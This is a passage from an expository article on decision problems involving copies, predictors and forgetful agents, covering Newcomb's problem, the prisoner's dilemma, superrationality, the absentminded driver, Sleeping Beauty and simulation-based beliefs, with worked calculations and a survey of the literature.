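# Simulation-based beliefs: decision problems against simulated copies of the agent

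## Playing against a copy: the problem as posed from 1969 to 1983

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when the result depends partly on things outside the agent's control. In most of its problems, those things do not vary with how the agent chooses. The top card of a deck, for example, is the same whether the player is bold or timid. In a smaller family of problems, the agent faces a copy of itself, someone who has predicted its choice, or a person who reasons in much the same way, and what that other party does varies with how the agent chooses. Philosophers call these problems Newcomblike, after the physicist William Newcomb, who devised the best known of them in 1960.

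Simulation-based beliefs are a recent proposal for handling such problems. An agent with these beliefs assigns some probability to being a simulation that the other party runs to decide how to act. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) developed the idea mathematically in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* CDT stands for causal decision theory, the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects are best. In the paper's terms, a policy is the set of probabilities with which an agent takes each available action. A dependant is a part of the environment, such as a copy, a twin or a predictor, whose policy depends on the agent's. A dependence function gives the dependant's policy for each policy the agent might have. The dispute behind the paper took shape between 1969 and 1983, and a very small game illustrates it.

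### Reasoning against a fixed opponent

An agent and its exact copy sit in separate rooms. Each can either keep 1 point or give it up so that the other gets 2. If both give, each ends with 1, and if neither does, each ends with 0. If only one gives, the giver ends with −1 and the other with 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, where giving is cooperating and keeping the point is defecting. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

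Let p be the probability that the agent cooperates and q the probability that the copy does. The agent loses 1 point with probability p and gains 2 points with probability q, so the agent's expected payoff is

2q − p.

Standard game theory evaluates a strategy by treating the opponents' strategies as given. For any fixed q, raising p by 0.1 lowers the agent's payoff by 0.1 points, so the best choice is p = 0. The same calculation applies to the copy. Mutual defection is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. John Nash defined the concept in 1950, and *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) describes it as game theory's default solution concept.

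The method makes sense against a stranger, whose strategy comes from a separate deliberation and doesn't depend on the agent's. But a copy's strategy comes from the same deliberation as the agent's. If q = p for every policy the agent might have, then pairs such as p = 0, q = 1 never occur, and the payoff becomes 2p − p = p. Raising p by 0.1 now gains 0.1 points, so the best policy is to cooperate with certainty. Both calculations use the same formula but make different assumptions about how q changes with p, and the payoffs alone don't determine which assumption is right.

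### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick, a philosopher at Harvard, introduced Newcomb's puzzle to philosophy in a 1969 essay. He restated it in 1974 for *Scientific American*, where the columnist Martin Gardner printed his account in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. A being with a superb record of predicting people's choices sets out two boxes. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1 million if the being predicted that the chooser would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the chooser would take both. After the prediction has been made, the chooser, who knows the rules, must take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only the second ("one-boxing"). Nozick added that the being leaves the second box empty if it expects the chooser to decide by a random event.

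| | $1 million in second box | Second box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 (prediction wrong) | $1,000 (prediction right) |
| Take only the second | $1,000,000 (prediction right) | $0 (prediction wrong) |

The dominance principle and the principle of maximising expected utility conflict here. Under the dominance principle, a chooser should prefer an act that does better in every state of the world. Taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead in each column, so a chooser who treats the columns as the states takes both. If the states are instead whether the prediction was right or wrong, neither act dominates. One-boxing is $999,000 better if the being was right, and two-boxing is $1,001,000 better if it was wrong. Since the being is almost always right, a chooser who maximises expected utility over these states takes one box.

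People have never agreed on whether to take one box or both. Of the first 148 letters from readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both. Professional philosophers lean the other way. In a 2020 survey cited in the encyclopedia entry *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% took both boxes and 31.2% took one. Newcomb favoured one box, and Benford (2010), who wrote several papers with him, recalled his reason as "why fight a God-like being?"

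The two answers correspond to two theories of rational choice. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), one should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome, so each outcome is weighted by the probability of the relevant state *given the act*. Under causal decision theory (CDT), outcomes are weighted by the plain probabilities of states that the act cannot causally influence. A textbook chapter, *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, calculates the values for a chooser who is 95% confident that the million is there given that they one-box, and 5% confident given that they two-box. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000. Under CDT, the chooser uses a single probability m that the million is in the box. One-boxing is then worth 1,000,000m and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000m + 1,000, which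 is 1,000 more for every value of m.

That last calculation has the same form as the one for fixed q. Fourny (2017) draws the connection explicitly, saying that two-boxing agrees with Nash's assumption that a player's choice is independent of what has already happened, and that one-boxing belongs to a non-Nashian way of reasoning about games.

### The dominance argument and the evidentialist reply

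The causalist argues that the contents of the second box are settled and the chooser will receive them either way, so the only open question is whether the chooser also receives $1,000. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* adds a friend who helped to fill the boxes and has agreed to signal which choice is better for the chooser. The friend will signal "take both" whether the second box is empty or full. A chooser who trusts the friend can therefore take both boxes without looking at the signal, or even having such a friend. Evidentialists have to accept the awkward consequence that a follower of EDT would pay not to learn what the second box contains.

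Nozick gave a case in which treating an act as evidence looks plainly foolish. A person knows that one of two men is their father, and that one of the two died of an inherited disease. The gene for the disease also inclines people towards scholarship. The person prefers an academic career to professional baseball but chooses baseball, reasoning that choosing academic life would be a sign of having the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The career decision changes the person's estimate of the risk without changing the risk.

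Evidentialists first reply that nobody accepts the dominance principle without restriction. A student who notes that not studying is more fun whether she passes or fails has a dominance argument for not studying. The argument is bad because passing is more likely if she studies. Dominance therefore applies only if acts and states are independent in some sense. Evidentialists say this independence must be probabilistic, so comparing acts state by state is illegitimate if the act changes how likely the states are. Nozick had formulated this position in the 1969 essay and rejected it because of the disease case.

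Defenders of EDT also have an answer to that case. If the gene works by producing a desire for scholarship, a person who notices the desire already has the evidence, and acting on it adds none. Newcomb's problem has no such earlier evidence, because the being's record concerns the choices themselves. Leslie (1991) rules it out more firmly by imagining a chooser who has faced the boxes twenty thousand times, deciding at the last moment and often as randomly as possible, and whose choice the predictor has foreseen every time. Nozick was also cautious about the disease case, and warned that one cannot settle a hard case merely by producing a similar case that is easy.

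Another argument for taking one box is that people who do so mostly leave with a million, while people who take both mostly leave with a thousand. Causalists answer that the two-boxers never had a million within reach. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* compares the problem to a choice between two buttons marked "dark" and "blonde", where pressing the button that matches one's hair pays a thousand to dark-haired people and a million to blonde people. Those who press "blonde" are mostly rich, but a dark-haired person would gain nothing by pressing it. The comparison is weaker than it looks because people already know their hair colour, so pressing a button tells them nothing new, whereas in Newcomb's problem the choice is the best evidence the chooser will get about the prediction.

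*Two-boxing is irrational* gives another argument for one-boxing, by asking what aim a two-boxer could have. Someone who has concluded that they will two-box expects about $1,000, and the only aim the choice then serves is "getting more than I would if I were to one-box". The paper argues that this phrase describes no intelligible aim. A causalist will reply that it is the aim a rational person should have. The two sides are using different tests of whether an act succeeds, and further examples involving boxes tend to confirm what readers already thought.

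### The opponent as a replica

Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that the prisoner's dilemma has the payoff structure of a "symmetricized" Newcomb's problem, in which each prisoner can be both chooser and predictor. Brams argued that cooperation can be the rational choice if each prisoner can predict the other, with one as leader and the other as follower.

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, went further and argued that the two problems are the same. In Lewis's version, each prisoner may take $1,000, and also receives $1 million if and only if the partner declines the thousand. Nothing a prisoner does now can affect whether they receive the million. Newcomb's problem is the same, except that the chooser receives the million if and only if someone has *predicted* that they will decline the thousand.

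Lewis removed that difference in steps. The prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice has no effect on it. Nobody need predict anything either, provided that some process takes place whose outcome could warrant a prediction, and that the million depends on that outcome. Lewis's leading example is simulation, in which someone makes a replica of the chooser, puts it in a replica of the predicament, and sees whether it takes its thousand. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus. It could also be a poor replica, and the most readily available one for a prisoner is another person in the same predicament, such as the partner in the other cell.

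The two theories conflict even if the replica is only slightly more reliable than a coin toss. Let A be the chooser's confidence that the replica will match if the chooser takes the thousand, and B the confidence that it will match if the chooser declines. Declining is worth B million, and taking is worth (1 − A) million plus a thousand. Let r be the ratio of the thousand to the million. Declining has the higher evidential value when A + B − 1 exceeds r, which means that the average of A and B must exceed (1 + r)/2. Since r = 0.001, the threshold is 0.5005.

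The small game with 1 and 2 points is Lewis's prisoner's dilemma at lower stakes. A player gives up 1 so that the partner gets 2, so r is one half and the threshold is 0.75. In the high-stakes version, cooperation looks attractive even on very weak evidence that the players are alike, partly because of the amounts of money chosen.

Lewis credited Nozick's 1969 essay with the limiting case, a prisoner's dilemma between twins who are extremely reliable guides to each other. Lewis held that one should defect even then, however alike the two prisoners are and however certain they may be of deciding alike, because each prisoner gets the million or fails to get it regardless of what that prisoner does. The identity of the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem therefore does not settle which choice is right, but it means that anyone who one-boxes because the predictor is reliable should also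 cooperate with a sufficiently similar partner. Lewis thought it also answered the complaint that Newcomb's problem is too fantastic to matter, since prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life".

### Superrationality

Four years later, the argument for cooperating with people like oneself reached a wide audience through a June 1983 *Scientific American* column, which Hofstadter (1985) reprinted in *Metamagical Themas*. The column described a letter he had sent to twenty friends, asking each to choose C (cooperate) or D (defect) once. That choice would count against each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators would earn $3 each, two defectors would earn $1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator would earn $5 while the cooperator earned nothing. Each friend would have earned $57 if all twenty had chosen C, and $19 if all had chosen D.

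Hofstadter starts from the idea that everyone who understands a valid argument must accept it. If the letter has a single rational answer, all rational recipients will reach it, just as two schoolchildren in distant counties both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. Only the all-C and all-D outcomes are then possible, and each player prefers all C. Hofstadter called thinkers superrational if they reason this way and take into account that the others do too. The argument is supposed to hold even if the others' answers are already on the table in sealed envelopes. A child who corrects 49 to 39 revises an opinion about what is already written on the other children's papers, without changing those papers.

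The column also considers superrational players who randomise. If both players in the two-person game cooperate with probability p, each expects 1 + 3p − p² dollars, which increases as p goes from 0 to 1. Hofstadter compares policies by assuming that the other player's policy changes with one's own, which is the same as setting q = p in the small game.

Fourteen of the twenty friends defected, earning $43 each, and six cooperated, earning $15 each. Several of the six had reasons unconnected with superrationality (one had flipped a coin, and another did not want to appear in print as a defector). Sidney Nagel defected for Lewis's reason, that nothing one player did would affect the others. Scott Buresh used introspection to predict what the other nineteen players would do. Buresh felt inclined to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed that the others were similar, and estimated that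 six or seven of the twenty would cooperate, which was very nearly right. Buresh then treated this estimate as fixed, computed the best response to it, and defected. Hofstadter thought Buresh had failed to follow the reasoning through, because the others could be expected to take the same last step, whereas a causalist would say that Buresh had used a good forecast correctly.

The experiment limits the scope of the superrational argument. The argument assumes that everyone in the group will reach the same answer, but these twenty players, whom Hofstadter had picked as very bright, did not. Hofstadter later wished that the letter had stressed the players' rationality more. But a player in the actual world has to judge how closely the others' reasoning follows their own, and the match is rarely exact.

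### Copies, predictors and similar reasoners

The literature of this period moves quickly between counterparts that differ in important ways, and the dependence function shows the differences. For an exact copy it is q = p, whether the copy draws its own random numbers or repeats the agent's act exactly. The expected payoff in the small game is p in both cases, because the agent's act determines only the cost and the copy's act determines only the gift.

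An imperfect predictor uses a process that is sensitive to the agent but sometimes errs. If it reproduces the agent's act with probability r and does the opposite otherwise, then q = rp + (1 − r)(1 − p), and the payoff in the small game is (4r − 3)p + 2(1 − r). This increases with p only if r is above 0.75, which is also Lewis's threshold. Below it, defection is best even for someone who takes full account of the dependence, so the two theories agree. The stakes in Newcomb's problem leave far more room for error. With the predictor that Cooper and colleagues consider, who is right 75% of the time, one-boxing is still worth $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000. A predictor is also not a player in game theory's sense, because it has no preferences among the outcomes.

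When the other person is a similar reasoner, such as a twin or a fellow prisoner, the dependence lies in what the agent can infer from her own policy about how that person probably thinks. Nobody has examined or duplicated anyone, so the function describes the agent's beliefs and could have almost any shape. Cooper and colleagues describe a bank robber, Dorothea, whose twin acts much as she does when she is undecided but is more indecisive, and still randomises somewhat even when Dorothea's choice is nearly certain. A single accuracy rate can't describe that relation. It is also much less natural to suppose that the twin contains a working simulation of Dorothea than that a predictor with a brain scanner does, so similar reasoners are the harder test for any theory built on simulation.

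### What the agent would have chosen beforehand

Stating the problem that the later work takes up also requires the idea of an ex ante optimal policy. This is the policy with the highest expected utility when judged before the problem begins, counting every dependant's response. It is to cooperate with certainty against an exact copy in the small game, and to one-box in Newcomb's problem. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene, 2018) traces the idea's history in philosophy through several authors, including David Gauthier, who proposed in 1986 to judge dispositions to choose, instead of single choices, by their expected utility.

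EDT and ex ante optimality agree about the standard Newcomb's problem, but they are different standards. Greene illustrates the difference with a version in which the chooser sees the contents of both boxes before deciding. Taking one box then gives no further evidence about whether the million is there, so evidentialists take both boxes, just as causalists do. An accurate predictor will have foreseen this, so both get only the thousand. Someone with a settled policy of leaving the thousand would have received the million.

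The ex ante standard also differs from CDT applied earlier. A causalist who can bind themselves before the being examines them has a causal reason to do so, because the commitment will affect the prediction. Cooper and colleagues point out that this depends on timing. If the being works from the chooser's DNA at birth, no later commitment affects the prediction, and the causalist still takes both boxes. Their standard of ex ante optimality treats the prediction as varying with the policy even then, as an evidentialist would.

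Causalists can accept all of this and keep their theory. They can agree that cooperating is the policy they would have wanted, and maintain that the agent now in the room loses a point by following it, because the agent cannot affect the copy's choice. Cooper and colleagues ask whether an agent who counts only causal effects can still reach the ex ante optimal policy. They keep the causal rule of choice and look for a solution in the agent's self-locating beliefs, the probabilities the agent gives to being one instance or another. In the small game, the agent in the room sees only the 1-point loss from cooperating. To cooperate on causal grounds, that agent would have to give some probability to being in a position where the same act causes the 2-point gift.

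## Beliefs about which moment it is: the absentminded driver, 1997 to 2022

An agent that forgets can be unsure which of two positions it occupies, even without a duplicate. From the 1990s, economists and philosophers studied people who face the same decision more than once and cannot tell the occasions apart. They worked out which beliefs would lead such a person to follow the plan that looked best beforehand. Cooper and colleagues start from these results.

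### Forgetting and copying

Game theorists usually assume perfect recall, which means that a player never forgets anything they once knew. When this assumption fails, the player has imperfect recall. Game theorists describe this with information sets, which are groups of decision points that the player cannot tell apart. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, gave the name absentmindedness to the case where one information set contains two points on the same path. The player can then pass one point and reach the other without knowing that they have already made a choice.

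An absentminded player cannot plan to do one thing on the first occasion and another on the second, because any instruction applies to both. If the policy involves chance, each occasion has its own random draw. An agent and its exact copy also share one policy, with q = p, and draw separately. But the absentminded player's two selves want the same thing, whereas the agent and the copy in the small game each want points for themselves.

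The model also covers cases without memory loss. Piccione and Rubinstein mention John Isbell's 1957 interpretation, in which the decision maker is an organisation whose members share the same interests and follow common instructions but cannot communicate. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) applies the model to software. Many users may run the same AI program in different places, or another party may run it in a simulation before trusting it in the real world. Each instance lacks information that the others have.

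### Sleeping Beauty

The philosophical debate about such beliefs centres on a puzzle that Adam Elga published in 2000. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, when she has no memory of the Monday awakening. Beauty knows all this. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

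Halfers answer 1/2, because Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once however the coin landed, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking. Thirders answer 1/3, because a third of the awakenings would follow heads if the experimenters repeated the procedure many times.

Halfers disagree about what Beauty's credence in heads should be once she is told that it is Monday. Suppose she gives 1/2 to heads and 1/4 to each of the two tails awakenings. If she rules out Tuesday and rescales in the ordinary way, her credence in heads rises to 2/3. This is odd, because the coin is fair and the experimenters need not toss it until Monday night. Double halfers avoid this result by keeping her credence at 1/2 after the news. For thirders, it rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

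### The driver's problem

In Piccione and Rubinstein's example, the forgetful person has a decision to make. A driver sits in a bar late at night, planning the trip home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. The second leads home, worth 4. A driver who passes both can only continue to a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and at either one the driver will not remember whether there was another before it.

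A driver who cannot randomise has two possible plans. Always exiting is worth 0 and always driving on is worth 1, so the driver plans to drive on. But at an intersection, a driver following that plan thinks the two locations equally likely. Exiting now seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, while driving on is worth only 1. The driver knew an intersection would come and wants the same things as before, yet now prefers to abandon the plan. The reasoning then becomes circular, because a driver who would exit at any intersection can only be at the first one, where exiting is the worse choice.

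Randomising improves the plan. Let p be the probability of driving on at each intersection. The driver gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the ex ante payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Randomising helps here because the driver is absentminded. Isbell proved that without absentmindedness, some plan with no randomising always does at least as well.

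### Generalised Thirding

To find out whether the driver still wants to abandon the plan, one needs to know what the driver should believe at an intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein mainly use a rule that later authors call Generalised Thirding (GT), and that some philosophers call the self-indication assumption. Under GT, credence in a position is proportional to the expected number of times the agent is in it. If #(s) is the number of visits to position s, an agent with policy π has the credence

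P(s | π) = E[#(s) | π] / Σ E[#(s′) | π],

where the sum runs over all the positions the agent might be in. The idea is that someone who played the problem again and again would find themselves in position s in this proportion of their decisions. In Sleeping Beauty, the expected number of visits is 1/2 for each of the three possible awakenings, so each has credence 1/3.

The driver always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second with probability p. The driver's credences in being at the first and second are therefore 1/(1 + p) and p/(1 + p), or 3/5 and 2/5 when p = 2/3. Unlike most beliefs, these credences depend on the driver's own policy.

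The conflict remains if the driver, on reconsidering, can choose a new policy for this intersection and any later one. With credences 3/5 and 2/5, the expected payoff of a new probability p is (3/5)(4p − 3p²) + (2/5)(4 − 3p), which is highest at p = 1/3. A driver who left the bar planning to drive on with probability 2/3 now prefers a probability of 1/3. Piccione and Rubinstein call a policy time consistent if the driver would not want to change it on reconsidering. Only p = 4/9 meets this condition, and its ex ante payoff is 32/27, or about 1.19, below the original plan's 4/3.

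### Ratifiable policies

The conflict disappears under a different assumption about what the driver controls. Suppose the driver can choose only the present act, and expects to follow the original policy at the other intersection regardless. At p = 2/3 the two acts have these values:

- Exiting is worth (3/5) × 0 + (2/5) × 4 = 8/5.
- Driving on is worth (3/5) × (⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1) + (2/5) × 1 = 8/5.

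The driver has no reason to prefer either act, and so no reason to depart from the policy. A policy is ratifiable if every act it assigns positive probability has the highest causal expected utility, assuming the agent follows the same policy everywhere else. Cooper and colleagues call a policy that is ratifiable with GT beliefs a CDT+GT policy.

Ratifiability does not give the driver a positive reason to use the odds 2 to 1, since any other odds would be just as good for this one act. But a driver who *expected* to use other odds would not be indifferent. For a general p, driving on is better than exiting by

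(4 − 6p)/(1 + p).

This is positive below 2/3 and negative above it, so p = 2/3 is the only ratifiable policy. The numerator is the slope of the ex ante payoff 4p − 3p², and the denominator is the expected number of intersections the driver reaches.

Piccione and Rubinstein proved that every ex ante optimal policy is a CDT+GT policy, so the agreement is general. The idea of the proof is to move a small probability ε from one act, a, to another, b, at every decision point in the information set. The chance that this changes the agent's act at two points in the same run is of order ε², so it can be ignored when ε is small enough. The change in the ex ante payoff is then ε times a sum over the decision points, where each term is the expected number of visits to a point multiplied by the gain from taking b instead of a at that point alone. Dividing this sum by the total expected number of visits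 gives exactly the gain that a causalist with GT beliefs calculates. So if the causalist prefers b to a, the small shift raises the ex ante payoff, and the original policy was not optimal.

The proof depends on weighting positions by the number of visits. Piccione and Rubinstein also considered a halfer's rule, under which a driver divides the probability of each complete trip equally among the intersections on it. At p = 2/3, this gives credences of 2/3 for the first intersection and 1/3 for the second. Driving on is then worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3, so a causalist would deviate from the optimal policy.

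Piccione and Rubinstein also found this rule reasonable, but pointed out that it exposes its user to a money pump. In a problem structured like Sleeping Beauty, the agent faces one decision after one result of a coin toss and two after the other. An agent who follows the rule will accept a bet that gains $1.10 if the toss led to one decision and loses $1 if it led to two. If the offer comes at every decision, the agent has an even chance of gaining $1.10 or losing $2.

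GT also supplies what the agent in the small game was missing. Suppose the agent cannot tell whether it is the original or the copy, and in either position cares only about the original's points. It gives each position credence 1/2. Cooperating gains 2 points if the agent is the copy and loses 1 if it is the original. The average gain is half a point, so a causalist cooperates. This result depends on the assumption about whose points matter, because a copy that wanted points for itself would count only its own loss from cooperating.

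### Why a ratifiable policy can be a bad one

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) turned the argument into an exact description of the CDT+GT policies, which Cooper and colleagues restate for their own setting. A policy π is a CDT+GT policy exactly when, for every act a, mixing a little of "always do a" into π changes ex ante utility at a rate that is zero or negative. So a causalist with GT beliefs, reasoning from inside the problem, applies the same test a planner would use to see whether a small adjustment helps.

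Passing that test does not make a policy optimal. Tewolde and colleagues show this with a game whose player chooses among L, C and R at two points that look alike, and later chooses between X and Y. The sequence L, R, X is worth 5, choosing R at once and then Y is worth 1, and every other path is worth 0. A player who always chooses C and would choose X gets 0, yet has no causal reason to change, because a single departure from C cannot produce both the L and the R needed for the 5. Mixing L and R equally and then choosing X would be worth 1.25. A small shift of size ε towards that mixture helps, but only by an amount of order ε², which the test does not detect.

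A ratifiable policy can be the worst one available. Suppose an agent chooses between two acts on two occasions it cannot tell apart, and earns 1 if its choices match. If it chooses the first act with probability p each time, the ex ante payoff is p² + (1 − p)², which is lowest at p = 1/2. That policy is still ratifiable, because an agent that expects to choose either act with equal probability on the other occasion gains nothing by acting differently on this one. CDT with GT therefore permits the best policy but does not require it, and an agent that starts with a bad ratifiable policy may have no reason to leave it.

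### What the driver controls

*Games and Economic Behavior* published Piccione and Rubinstein's paper in 1997 together with several responses. Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry held that only one approach was correct, in which the driver determines the act only at the present intersection but knows that the same reasoning applies at the other one. This assumption makes p = 2/3 ratifiable. Aumann and colleagues conceded that it may also admit poor policies, and said that an absentminded person can coordinate only at the planning stage.

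Itzhak Gilboa dropped the planning stage and treated the driver as two agents, each equally likely to act first and each taking the other's behaviour as given. The symmetric equilibrium of that game is the optimal policy. But Piccione and Rubinstein, replying to the whole group in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), pointed out that the game also has an asymmetric equilibrium in which one agent exits and the other drives on. Its payoff is 2, which no single driver can achieve, because one driver cannot have two policies.

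Other contributors placed the limits of control elsewhere. Battigalli (1997) let a person who reconsiders a plan change the present act, and also later acts in situations that the plan would never have reached. The person cannot change later acts in situations the plan did provide for, because whoever acts there has no way of learning that the plan has changed. Piccione and Rubinstein answered that a person may be able to send orders but not information, as when an officer in the field cannot describe the enemy's position to the artillery but can still tell it to fire. Joseph Halpern had the driver assume that any reconsideration happens at the first intersection, which also restores p = 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein could not see why a driver who wants to change the plan should conclude that this is the first intersection, when a driver content with the plan concludes nothing about where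 he is.

Adam Grove and Halpern raised a separate puzzle about value. The trip is worth 4/3 in the bar, but 8/5 at an intersection with GT beliefs and the same policy. A driver who would have considered 4/3 fair compensation for giving up the trip now refuses it, despite having learned nothing. The value rises because GT counts visits, which gives extra weight to trips that get past the disastrous first exit. This does not affect which policies are ratifiable, but a GT agent's estimate of its expected payoff can differ from the ex ante estimate even when GT and ex ante reasoning support the same policy.

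Piccione and Rubinstein did not consider the matter settled. Aumann, Hart and Perry had said it would take a "mysterious psychic process" for the driver to control the choice at the other intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein asked what mysterious process leads a driver to treat the present choice as a one-time exception that is no evidence of what the driver will do in an identical situation later. Evidentialists ask causalists the same question about copies of an agent, and here the "copy" is the same driver at a later intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein considered both assumptions plausible and neither universally valid, though they thought it obvious that a driver who could commit in the bar should commit to the optimal policy.

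Later theorists have mostly built on the assumption that the agent controls only the present act. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, extended it to games with several players and proved that the resulting equilibria always exist in finite games, whereas ordinary Nash equilibria may not exist when players forget. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) distinguishes the driver's story from the formal models of it and finds no contradiction in the story itself.

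### Evidential decision theory with double halving

Evidentialists can also reach the optimal policy, but they need different beliefs. An EDT agent assumes that whatever it does now, it also does at every other point in the same information set. The matching beliefs come from generalised double halving, a rule that assigns probabilities to complete histories. The agent rules out histories that never pass through the present information set and rescales the probabilities of the rest, giving no extra weight to those that pass through it twice. The driver is certain to reach an intersection, so every possible trip keeps its ex ante probability. An evidentialist at an intersection therefore values each policy at 4p − 3p² and picks p = 2/3.

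The two pairings are closely related because each counts repeated decisions exactly once. Take a world with ex ante probability c in which the agent decides N times, and a bet that gains x each time. A causalist thirder gives the world a weight proportional to cN and counts a gain of x. An evidentialist halfer gives it weight c and counts a gain of Nx. In both cases, the product of weight and gain is proportional to cNx. A causalist halfer omits the factor N, while an evidentialist thirder includes it twice.

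Tewolde and colleagues restate a hierarchy that Oesterheld and Conitzer proved. Every ex ante optimal policy is acceptable to an EDT agent with double halving, and every policy acceptable to that agent is a CDT+GT policy. Their game with the 5-point prize separates the levels:

| Policy | Ex ante utility | Acceptable under EDT with double halving | Acceptable under CDT with GT |
|---|---|---|---|
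| Always C, then X | 0 | No | Yes |
| Always R, then Y | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| L or R with equal probability, then X | 1.25 | Yes | Yes |

The evidentialist abandons C because changing the policy at one look-alike point counts as changing it at both. But the evidentialist can still get stuck at R and Y, where improvement would require changing the policy in two information sets together. If the problem has only one information set, as the driver's does, EDT with double halving accepts only the ex ante optimal policies, which is an advantage over CDT with GT.

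### Bets against Beauty

Philosophers have tried to choose between these combinations by looking for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that an agent accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* treats this approach as a special case of attaching decisions to the puzzle, working out which decisions follow from each belief, and asking whether the resulting behaviour is reasonable.

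In *Beauty and the bets*, Hitchcock (2004) used a Dutch book to argue for a credence of 1/3. On Sunday Beauty can buy a bet that gains 15 on tails and loses 15 on heads. At each awakening she can buy one that gains 10 on heads and loses 10 on tails. A halfer considers each bet fair. If she accepts them all, she loses 5 whether the coin lands heads or tails, because after tails she buys the second bet twice.

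This works only if Beauty is a causalist. An evidentialist halfer assumes that if she accepts now, she also accepts on the other day, so she compares a gain of 10 with a loss of 20 and declines. Briggs (2010) constructed a different set of bets that guarantees a loss for evidentialist thirders, and proved that causalist thirders and evidentialist halfers are immune to Dutch books.

Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, found a gap in that protection. Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information whenever she wakes. In Conitzer's variant, the experimenters wake her on both days, in rooms of different colours. One coin determines whether the Monday room is white or black. A second determines whether the Tuesday room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. Before the experiment, Beauty can pay 20 for a bet that returns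 42 if the second coin lands on grey. Each time she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a bet that returns 33 if the second coin landed on "opposite".

| Net gain if Beauty accepts every bet | Second coin: grey | Second coin: opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Bet before the experiment | 22 | −20 |
| Bets in white or black rooms | −24 (one bet) | 18 (two bets) |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

Everyone accepts the bet before the experiment because it gains 1 on average. Suppose Beauty wakes in a white room. A white room appears exactly once in three of the four equally likely colour sequences, and two of those three have "opposite", so halfers and thirders agree on a credence of 2/3 in "opposite". A causalist declines the new bet because it costs 24 and she expects it to return 22. An evidentialist reasons that the black room presents the same choice, so if she accepts here she also accepts there.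 She accepts because she expects to gain (2/3) × 18 − (1/3) × 24 = 4, but together with the first bet this guarantees her a loss.

Conitzer explains the error as a biased selection of cases. The evidentialist in a white room counts what she would do in black rooms, but being in a white room rules out the black-then-grey sequence, the one where accepting in a black room costs her money. The policy of accepting these bets loses 3 on average when judged beforehand.

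An evidentialist could escape the bets by treating her choice in the white room as no evidence about her choice in the black room. Tewolde and colleagues build this restriction into their definition of EDT, under which a change of policy applies only at decision points where the agent has the same information. Conitzer thinks the restriction is hard to justify. If Beauty knew from a brain scan that the colour of the room had no effect on her decisions, it would be unreasonable for her to treat her choice in one room as no evidence about her choice in the other. The bets still work against her if she is only 99% confident that the two choices match.

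Conitzer also gives a version without memory loss, in which two Beauties are psychological twins who share a bank account, and one wakes for the white room and the other for the black. They fall for the same bets. Conitzer is more hesitant to call the pair irrational, since game theorists are used to rational individuals who do badly together. But the twins want exactly the same thing, unlike the players in the usual examples, such as the prisoner's dilemma. Conitzer adds that the argument does not seem to apply where a choice is evidence about something other than a similar choice, such as a predictor's decision. Evidentialists might restrict their theory to such cases, but Conitzer is unsure that they can do so coherently, and thinks the result should still worry anyone sympathetic to the restricted theory.

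*A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) uses a generalised Sleeping Beauty case to construct a Dutch book against causalists with a credence of 1/3, the pairing that Briggs had found safe. Combined with Hitchcock's bets, it would make a causalist exploitable with either credence, 1/3 or 1/2. According to the paper, this happens because CDT lets outcomes the agent knows to be impossible influence the decision. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) likewise answers Hitchcock by rejecting CDT for this problem and keeping the credence of 1/2.

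A causalist may instead deny that losing money in this way is a sign of irrationality. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* describes a game in which causalists lose $5 when paired with each other, while evidentialists paired with each other gain $5 on average. The causalist loses because of her partner. She would have won $15 on average if paired with an evidentialist, and would have expected to lose $15 if she had played the evidentialist's way against another causalist. Two-boxers give the same defence, that the better result was never available to them. It is less convincing when the partner is the same person on another day, because the two then share the same money and neither gains from the other's loss.

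## Could the agent be the predictor's simulation? Arguments from 2005 onward

The absentminded driver doesn't know which intersection he is at because he can't remember whether he has already passed one. Several writers have argued that someone facing Newcomb's two boxes, who has forgotten nothing, should have a similar doubt about whether they are the real chooser or a simulation. The predictor may be so accurate because it simulates people, and a simulated person would also see two boxes and wonder which to take.

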